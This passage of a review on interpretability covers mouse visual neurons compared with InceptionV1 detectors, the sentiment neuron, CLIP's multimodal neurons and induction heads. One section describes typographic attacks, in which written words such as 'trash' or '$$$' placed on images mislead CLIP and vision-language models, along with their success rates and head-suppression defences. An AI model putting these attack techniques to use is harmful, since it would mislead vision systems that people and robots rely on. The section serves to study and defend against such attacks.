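The most relevant evidence so far comes from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. They wanted to know which changes to an image a neuron is invariant to, meaning that its response stays high. The classic example of invariance is the complex cell, which responds to stripes at a particular angle regardless of exactly where the light and dark bands fall, whereas a simple cell needs the bands in the right places.

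The team showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while a microscope recorded calcium signals from thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to new images. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise, was 0.71. Researchers can test millions of images on such a model, called a "digital twin" of the recorded neurons, which is far more than they could show a mouse.

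For each neuron, the team first applied feature visualisation to its twin to get the image that excited it most. They then generated 20 variants by minimising

average shortfall below 85% of the best image's response − λ × distance between the two most similar variants

The shortfall term keeps the neuron's response to every variant high, the distance term pushes the variants apart, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The features shared by all 20 images are necessary for a strong response, which persists when the other features change.

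The team then showed the images to the same neurons in the living mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the variants produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, below the predicted 85%. Control images matched the best image more closely, pixel for pixel, than any variant did, but randomly altered versions produced only 55% of the response to the variants, and similar patches of photographs produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerate the specific changes found in the variants, and a general resemblance to the best image is not enough to drive them as strongly.

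In many neurons, the tolerated changes were confined to one part of the receptive field, the area of the image to which the neuron responds. That part could contain almost any crop from a particular texture, while the other had to contain a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues called this bipartite invariance and tested the description by building images from it. Images that combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture produced 86% of the response to the original variants, compared with 31% for images made entirely from texture crops. Both parts of the field contributed to the response, but the textured part contributed more. Blanking it out of the best image reduced the response to 33%, compared with 74% when the fixed part was blanked out.

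In about 77% of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, the textured part had a higher typical frequency than the fixed part, which may link these neurons to the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The researchers then took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and its background with striped patterns of various frequencies and angles. For 99.1% of the neurons, the image that excited the neuron most contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells instead responded best to one uniform striped pattern.

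### How close the match is

On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah said that researchers had found high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and that follow-up work then "discovered them in rats or mice". Ding and colleagues made a more limited claim in their discussion section, writing that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the artificial detectors and may be a common feature of boundary detection in artificial and biological systems.

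The more limited claim fits the evidence better, mainly because the tests of frequency and boundaries used the digital twins. In the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), co-author Alexander Ecker said that the predicted images were "not fantasies of our AI model". The experiments in living mice support this for the images and for the division of the receptive field. Many of those images also contained a difference in frequency, but the team did not vary frequency alone in the animals. A direct test in mice would be especially valuable because the twins are convolutional networks, the type in which researchers first found high-low frequency detectors.

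Even in the twins, frequency had a fairly weak effect on responses to ordinary photographs. The median correlation between predicted response and frequency was 0.09 in the textured part and −0.14 in the fixed part. These signs are as expected for a high-low frequency detector, but something else must explain most of the variation.

The mouse neurons also seem more selective about patterns. When the researchers replaced a neuron's texture with other neurons' textures, its response in the living mouse fell to 74%. Replacing the fixed part with random patches of photographs reduced it to 55%. In InceptionV1, the two mixtures respond to fine and coarse patterns in general. A neuron that depends on a particular coarse pattern beside a particular fine texture may serve a similar purpose, but it is not quite the same detector.

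The detectors in InceptionV1 are also a distinct family of fifteen neurons in a layer of 256, whereas roughly three quarters of the sampled mouse neurons leaned towards higher frequencies in the textured part. In the mouse, this looks more like a widespread tendency than a specialised cell type.

There is also no match yet between circuits in the mouse brain and in InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues examined wiring in a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a reconstruction of its neurons' connections. Across 19 neurons and their 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to be more tolerant of changes than the sending one. The increase was 0.16 on their index, compared with 0.14 for nearby unconnected pairs. This supports a general account in which cells build tolerance by combining simpler inputs, but it does not show whether a bipartite neuron combines separate fine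 and coarse signals as InceptionV1 does. The team said more complete reconstructions would allow finer tests of how several inputs together shape a bipartite neuron.

### What the prediction is worth

The timing favours the prediction, since *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, two years before the mouse group presented early results. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022) described a general search for what neurons respond to and what changes they tolerate. Ding, Tran and colleagues titled their 2023 preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. The 2026 paper presents the frequency hypothesis as a result of analysing the images. A group that was not looking for high-low frequency detectors was less likely to identify them by mistake.

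The two research communities overlapped slightly, however. Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn for discussing possible connections with neuroscience, and Sanborn is also listed as an author on the 2026 paper, though not on the 2022 abstract or the 2023 preprint. The two-part structure therefore predates Sanborn's listing as an author, while the comparison with artificial networks may have come later.

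A bigger weakness is that the prediction ruled out little. Olah and colleagues did not specify a species, a brain area, how many neurons to expect or how similar they had to be. If the mouse neurons had shown no difference in frequency, nobody would have had to give up universality, because the detectors were only a candidate. The result is still better evidence than a resemblance noticed without prior suggestion, because the essay had named this one feature as a possible future discovery. But it is weaker than the extremely strong evidence that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

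The finding also concerns an early stage of vision, where similarities are easiest to explain. Animals and image classifiers both have to separate objects from backgrounds, and both can use changes in texture to do so. Ding and colleagues noted that people, too, often see the higher-frequency region as the object. Later layers depend more on the task. InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs because it was trained to distinguish around a hundred breeds in ImageNet, and there is no reason to expect the same neurons in a mouse. Even within early vision, Ding and colleagues left open whether their finding extends to primates, whose V1 is organised somewhat differently.

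Work on macaques has begun to produce comparable descriptions of neurons at a later visual stage, though not of high-low frequency detectors. A 2026 *Nature* study by Benjamin Cowley and colleagues, which Neuroscience News covered in *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, modelled neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the primate visual system. The researchers trained a network with 60 million parameters to predict the neurons' responses, then compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. The small models shared similar early filters but combined them differently to produce each neuron's preferences. One model neuron, which detected dots, was simple enough for the team to work out its mechanism and propose a circuit that experimenters could look for in V4. InceptionV1 has detectors for small circles and eyes in mixed3a, the same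 layer as the high-low frequency family. If the proposed circuit exists in monkeys, researchers could compare it with the InceptionV1 circuit connection by connection.

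## The sentiment neuron and CLIP's multimodal neurons

Besides neurons for curves and changes of texture, researchers have found neurons that seem to respond to more abstract things, such as the sentiment of a review or a comic-book hero, and have named them accordingly. A name like "the sentiment neuron" can imply that the neuron responds to sentiment, that it responds to nothing else, and that the model relies on it. Each of these claims needs its own test. To check that a neuron responds to a concept, researchers can present the concept in many forms and record the activation. To check that it responds to nothing else, they have to examine what produces its activations, including the weak ones. To check that the model relies on the neuron, they have to intervene on it.

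### One unit for the mood of a review

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and updated a state of 4,096 numbers after each one. Its only task was to predict the next byte, and the training data had no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

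To see what the state contained, the team ran labelled reviews through the model, kept the state after the last byte, and trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using a weighted sum of the 4,096 units. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. With few labelled examples, it did better when its training penalised large weights in a way that favoured using few units. This suggested that most units were irrelevant, and the team found one unit that stood out when they inspected the weights.

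A simple cut-off on that unit's final value correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in that one value.

They also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated reviews by repeatedly predicting the next byte. At +1 the model produced praise for hammocks and kitchen cords, and at −1 it produced mostly complaints. The control was imperfect, since one review generated at −1 began "Great little item". The team suggested this might be because the training data contained over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment shows that the unit can change the model's output, but not that the unit is necessary to produce it.

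### What remained without the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the published model to train new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron. Their accuracy on four sets of reviews was:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
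| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Using only the neuron lowered accuracy by about three points on every dataset except IMDB, which the original team had used for its comparison.

Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron alone. When they removed units from the highest-weighted down, the classifier still matched the neuron with only about 100 units left. This is strong evidence against the claim that nearly all the model's information about sentiment is in one neuron. The neuron is still an unusually compact summary, since it takes around a hundred other units to match it. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the model again,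 a similar neuron appeared with positive and negative swapped, so the neuron was not an accident of one training run.

The deletion removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs. The neuron was still active while the model processed each review, so other units may have received sentiment information from it. Neither paper reports switching the neuron off during processing and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next byte, which would show how much the model itself relies on it.

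The word "sentiment" may also be too broad, because a reader would probably expect it to mean a verdict on the whole review. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford set cut the accuracy of the all-units classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%, but barely affected a classifier that used the state averaged over the whole sentence. On longer IMDB reviews, accuracy held up after one added word but not after ten. This experiment used the whole state rather than the neuron alone, but the results fit the original team's description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

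The later paper *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction in a large language model's activations, rather than a single neuron, captures most of the distinction between positive and negative text across a range of tasks. It also reports that intervening on this direction changes the model's behaviour. Radford and colleagues had speculated that their network's unit-by-unit state updates might encourage features to line up with single units.

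### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Nobody can test a neuron on every possible input, so a claim that it responds to only one kind of input depends on the inputs tested. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), the BERT study that Sharkey and colleagues cited, shows how misleading a single dataset can be. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

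The team repeated the exercise with randomly chosen neurons and four collections of text. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time without knowing whether these were a neuron's top sentences or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

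Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three sources. The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction depend on the collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the extreme ones often have something in common even if the neuron does not encode it. Finally, some annotators were much more likely than others to see patterns.

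Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did (82%). This is weaker evidence against neurons in general than it sounds, because the "neurons" in this study were coordinates of the vector that BERT outputs for a sentence, not units in an MLP block. As with the residual stream, there is little reason to expect such coordinates to have meanings of their own. The warning about datasets applies more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues paired neurons with common words and checked whether each word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairings showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four.

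### Spider-Man and the other neurons of CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in the half of CLIP that processes images, rather than text, that respond to the same subject in very different forms. Neuron 244 in the RN50x4 version responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings, and to pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar neuron in humans, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

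Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons they found into families, including regions of the world, people, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands and fictional universes. Some neurons respond to the number of copies of an object. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the team judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% unexplained.

To see what the names left out, Cammarata repeated the blind labelling used for the curve detector 3b:379, with images from every activation band, from strongest inhibition to strongest excitation. The images came from the same source as CLIP's training data, which partly protects against the problem in the BERT study. Finding enough images for the most extreme bands required searching through millions.

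More than 90% of the images that raised the activation of a neuron labeled "Donald Trump" above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of political associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker responses, while rainbow flags and pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed the activation below zero. A neuron labeled "East Africa" responded most strongly to flags and country names, but at medium strength, which is far more common, it responded mostly to people's apparent ethnicity. Neither the label nor a gallery of the neuron's top images would reveal this. Sampling images by activation band shows what produces a given response, but not how often a neuron fails to respond to its subject.

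CLIP can recognise many concepts that have no neuron of their own. OpenAI staff noticed that it could often identify their photographs as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes from a particular neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. The city also did not break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". Every CLIP model the team examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom, which seemed to be grouped with Europe. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model examined.

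CLIP's text half distinguishes far more emotions than the image half has emotion neurons, but combinations of neurons can represent some of the others. The team found that "bored", for example, corresponds roughly to a "relaxed" neuron plus a "grumpy" one. They checked such combinations by artificially raising the leading neuron's activation on a blank image, which made the matching emotion word score higher. This shows that the neuron can affect the model's answer but, as with the sentiment neuron, it does not show what the model would lose without it.

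### Typographic attacks

If the written word activates the same neuron as the object, a label might override what the picture shows. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and worked on the sentiment neuron, first noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested using text to attack it. Neuron 1330 responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and writing "$$$" over a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten notes could also cause misclassifications.

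The team measured this typographic attack by printing text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7% of the pixels. CLIP classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when the text was "trash", and 36.4% as piggy banks when it was "$$$". The team had found both attacks by looking for neurons that responded to text, but it found others, including "pizza" and "rifle", by trying the names of ImageNet classes. OpenAI described the piggy-bank attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire. That may well be part of the explanation, but the text reaches the rest of the network too, so we can't tell from the attack alone how much this neuron contributes.

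*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested the weakness on 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten sticky notes, where each model had to choose between the object and the written word. The writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across 99 models of CLIP's general type. OpenAI's RN50 version of CLIP scored 97.8% with the writing covered but only 36.6% with it visible, so it usually chose the word. GPT-4o, which combines vision with a large language model, fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%. The size of the language model seems to matter, since the largest LLaVA model scored 84.9% and a much smaller one 58.4% with the same OpenAI image encoder. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) used physical stickers to test similar attacks on household robots.

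Earlier defences for CLIP included further training and adding a learned prefix to the text that it compares with the image. Several recent defences instead suppress attention heads in vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token and collect information about the whole image in an extra summary token. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the summary token at each layer to find where it encoded the object and where it encoded the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, just after a few heads that attended unusually strongly to text.

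Hufe and colleagues then switched off these heads' contributions to the summary token one by one, keeping each change that helped against attacks and stopping before ordinary accuracy fell by a full point. The final set contained at most about a tenth of the heads. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose by up to 22 points. In a separate test, the attacks became stronger when they increased the heads' attention to the image patches and weaker when they reduced it. This is direct evidence that the model relies on these heads when a word overrides an object, which nobody had shown for the finance neuron. The method also worked on a model for diagnosing skin lesions, where written labels had cut accuracy by up to 22 points and switching off heads recovered up to 19.

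In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the text-reading heads without labelled images by breaking each head's output into sparse features. In some heads, the features responded to images that looked alike, such as a set of mallards. In the text-reading heads, they responded to unrelated scenes that shared only the presence of writing. Suppressing the text-reading heads raised average accuracy on one set of attacked photographs from 45.6% to 82.4% across five CLIP models, compared with 63.7% for *Dyslexify*, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one point. A version that suppressed a head only when its output was unusually strong reached 76.8% on the attacked photographs and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.2 points.

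These repairs carry over poorly to larger systems that attach a language model to the image encoder. Such systems often use all the patch tokens, so text can bypass a defence that protects only the summary token. The same team's earlier paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), switched off text-reading heads entirely in seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families. Average accuracy on attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. For closed models, whose neurons and heads outsiders can't access, *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaced suspicious text in the image with two different irrelevant texts and compared the model's answers. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by attacks and spoiled at most about 1% of correct answers.

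## Induction heads in transformer language models

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier and A comes up again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021, in small transformers without MLP blocks. A year later they suggested that it might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without further training. Although researchers worked out early on what induction heads do, they then disagreed about how much of a language model's behaviour these heads explain.

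### How the two heads work together

If each word and the full stop is one token, a model reading "Ada Kemp opened the door. Ada" has to predict the next token from position 7, the second "Ada". General knowledge of English is little help in predicting an uncommon surname like "Kemp", but the surname appears earlier in the text.

The process starts with a previous-token head in an early layer. At every position, this head attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The vector at position 2 then contains the identities of both the current token, "Kemp", and the previous token, "Ada".

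The induction head is in a later layer. Like any attention head, it computes a query from the current position, compares it with a key from each position so far, and attends where the two match. At position 7, the query represents the current token, "Ada". Each key represents the token before its position, as written by the previous-token head. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there. Its output raises the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, for "Kemp".

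This takes two layers, so ordinary one-layer transformers have no induction heads. A head computes its attention from the vectors at the two positions it compares, so the token before "Kemp" can't affect the result unless a head in an earlier layer has copied it into position 2. Unlike a memorised table of common word pairs, the rule works for any A and B, even in sequences of random tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the follow-up study by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that measured how complete this description is. Scherlis took a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones, and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the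 difference in loss. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches and to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches two tokens long recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

### How to recognise an induction head

Reading the mechanism from the weights is much harder in models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. They tested heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that the model could not rely on which words usually go together. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

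The usual score measures prefix matching. For *n* random tokens repeated once,

score = average, over positions *i* in the second copy, of the attention from *i* to *i* − *n* + 1

Suppose the sequence is "cup red seven moss cup red seven moss", so *n* = 4. At position 5, the second "cup", the head should attend to position 2, the first "red". At positions 6, 7 and 8, it should attend to positions 3, 4 and 5. If a head puts 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 of its attention on these targets, its score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. A head that always attends to the previous token scores zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.16 here, but about 0.02 on the 64-token sequences that Arditi (2026) used in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*.

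A behavioural definition can cover more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The prefix-matching score also does not measure copying, and some heads with high scores attend to the right token and then lower its probability.

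The test is easy to run on public models, and it identifies individual heads by layer and number. In another comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reported that head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL appears to be an induction head. In GPT-2 small, induction heads are one component of the circuit for identifying indirect objects.

### The sudden improvement early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, saving copies of each during training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. The difference shows how much the extra context helps.

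The gain from in-context learning was below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the context as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the otherwise smooth loss curve had a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

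To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key from the position before:

new key at *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job for it, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

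The strongest evidence came from ablations of small models without MLP blocks, where induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning. The team had no ablations for the full-scale models, where a complete set would have taken a lot of compute. Instead, they gave examples, such as heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test and also do more abstract matching. One attends to the matching word when a text repeats a sentence in another language. Another, given lines of words that follow simple templates, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template.

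On this basis, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large models, but called the evidence preliminary and indirect. The paper rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLP blocks, medium and causal in small models with them, and medium and correlational in large models. It also warned that the evidence was stronger for the jump in in-context learning during training than for the end of training, because a lot could change inside a model while the measure of in-context learning stayed flat.

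Later accounts often omitted the grading of the evidence. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings carry over to full-scale transformers. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) described induction heads as "believed to be critical for enabling in-context learning abilities".

The two meanings of "in-context learning" made it easier to overextend the results on induction heads. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few solved examples and the model has to solve the next one. Olsson and colleagues described both meanings and chose the other one, the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens, because it was more general. A reader who missed that choice could mistake a result about predicting the 500th token of a web page for a result about learning tasks from examples.

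### The case for few-shot learning

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran some of the missing ablations on two large public models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy directly. In one task, the model saw four-letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of new sequences correctly. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, cut this to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%.

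They then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage from removing the heads came from losing the induction pattern.

This is good evidence that large models use induction-like attention for some few-shot tasks. But "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt, and the prompt always contains the right answer, so a head that copies from similar earlier cases is well suited to the task. Such a head would be less obviously useful when the answer isn't in the prompt.

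### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival that other researchers had found, the function vector (FV) head. The output of an FV head encodes which task the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then take prompts in which the example answers have been shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task, and substitute the average for the head's normal output:

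FV score = probability of the correct answer with the substitution − probability without it

A high score means that the head's output alone can tell the rest of the model what to do.

Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector (FV) score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But a typical FV head had a higher induction score than about 90% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on FV score. Ablating induction heads could look damaging because some of them also carry function vectors.

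In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, but less than removing FV heads did. They then repeated the test while keeping the top FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced it sharply. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

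Olsson and colleagues, however, had measured the difference in loss. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did. Much of the apparent conflict between the papers therefore comes from measuring different things.

The comparison somewhat favors the FV score, which selects heads by their causal effect on few-shot prompts. The ablations also measure few-shot accuracy, although mostly on different tasks. The induction score selects heads by where they attend in random text, so there was less reason to expect a large effect. An FV score also measures what a head's output can do without explaining how the head identifies the task. Explaining that requires a study more like *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025), which traced the flow of information in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks and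 found a two-step process for combining the examples.

Other heads may also account for some of the abstract abilities in the 2022 examples. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept" induction heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens and are responsible for tasks like translating a word. When they ablated the ordinary token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

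### Training a model with less reason to copy

Induction heads could still matter as a stage of development. In the Pythia models, a public series with saved training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads had high induction scores early on and lost them as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction helps models learn the more complex FV mechanism. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing a head shows that the finished model needs it, not that the head's formation gave the model the ability.

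Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they left out the loss wherever the correct token completed a pair that had already occurred, which was the case for 31.7% of all tokens. Those tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. As a control, they left out the loss at the same number of random positions for the first 5,000 steps of training a third model.

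By step 5,000, the standard model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the control with 93.5%, but the model with the copying signal removed reached only 13.3%. In that model, one head scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point in training, compared with 12 in the standard model.

The team then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks in which the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". In some of these tasks only a few answers are possible, so the right one often turns up among the examples by chance. They therefore also tested the models with examples that never shared the correct answer:

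| Accuracy at the end of training | Standard model | Copying signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, ordinary examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, correct answer kept out | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Copying can look like learning a task, most clearly in the sentence-level tasks. On these, the standard model scored four times as high as the model trained without the copying signal, but only when the answer was available to copy. Across all 34 tasks, the ability to learn a task appeared at about the same point in training in both models, and both formed function vector (FV) heads.

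Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the difference in loss using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the sudden jump disappeared even in the standard model. The 2022 measurement was therefore sound, but the jump mostly reflected the model learning to copy.

The experiment weakens the stepping-stone idea but does not rule it out, because the altered model kept some ability to copy and a little induction might be enough. A stricter version, which also left out near-matches such as the same word with and without a leading space, cut random copying by 89%. This version still beat the standard model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly when the correct answer was kept out of the examples. However, accuracy was low in all the models, and the largest the team trained had 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models may learn harder tasks differently.

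### How the heads form, and how they move

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no sign that a particular piece of training data sets off the sharp jump. The samples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over training, and samples from before or after the jump could substitute for those in the middle of it. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window.

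Induction heads can form suddenly even when their parts develop gradually, because several parts have to be in place at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divided the circuit into five computations, from attending to the previous token to copying the answer, then grouped these into three subcircuits and traced the abrupt change to their interaction. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and context size predicts fairly well when the heads form, whatever the size of the model. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the second token follows the first.

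Learning in a single jump may be specific to copying. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) changed the standard copying exercise so that a model had to infer a task from examples. The model developed this ability in several phases, each with its own circuit.

Individual induction heads are less stable during training than the function they perform. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied three models of about a billion parameters and found that induction appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, but that the heads responsible changed considerably afterwards. Some of the dominant heads stopped showing the induction pattern altogether. A reference to an induction head therefore needs to include the training checkpoint as well as the layer and head number.

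### A case where induction is enough

Induction heads sometimes explain more than researchers expected. In a 2025 study, Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave language models long random walks across it, such as "apple bird milk sand", in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The models learned to predict legal moves. When the researchers plotted the average activation for each word in two dimensions, the points formed the grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and uses this map to choose the next word.

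Arditi proposed that the model just recalls word pairs it has seen. If "bird" has followed "apple" once, the two are neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid prediction after "apple". In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the four strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and ablating the top 32 reduced it to 0.40. Ablating 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

The map remained when the top 32 induction heads were removed, but not when the top 32 previous-token heads were. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads add to each word some information about the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. To check whether such mixing could produce a grid, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round was enough to make the grid appear. The map may therefore be a by-product of the first half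 of the induction circuit rather than something the model uses.

Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words, and this delay is still unexplained. Accuracy kept rising with more context after Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, so either weaker induction heads or some other mechanism must have contributed.

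## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

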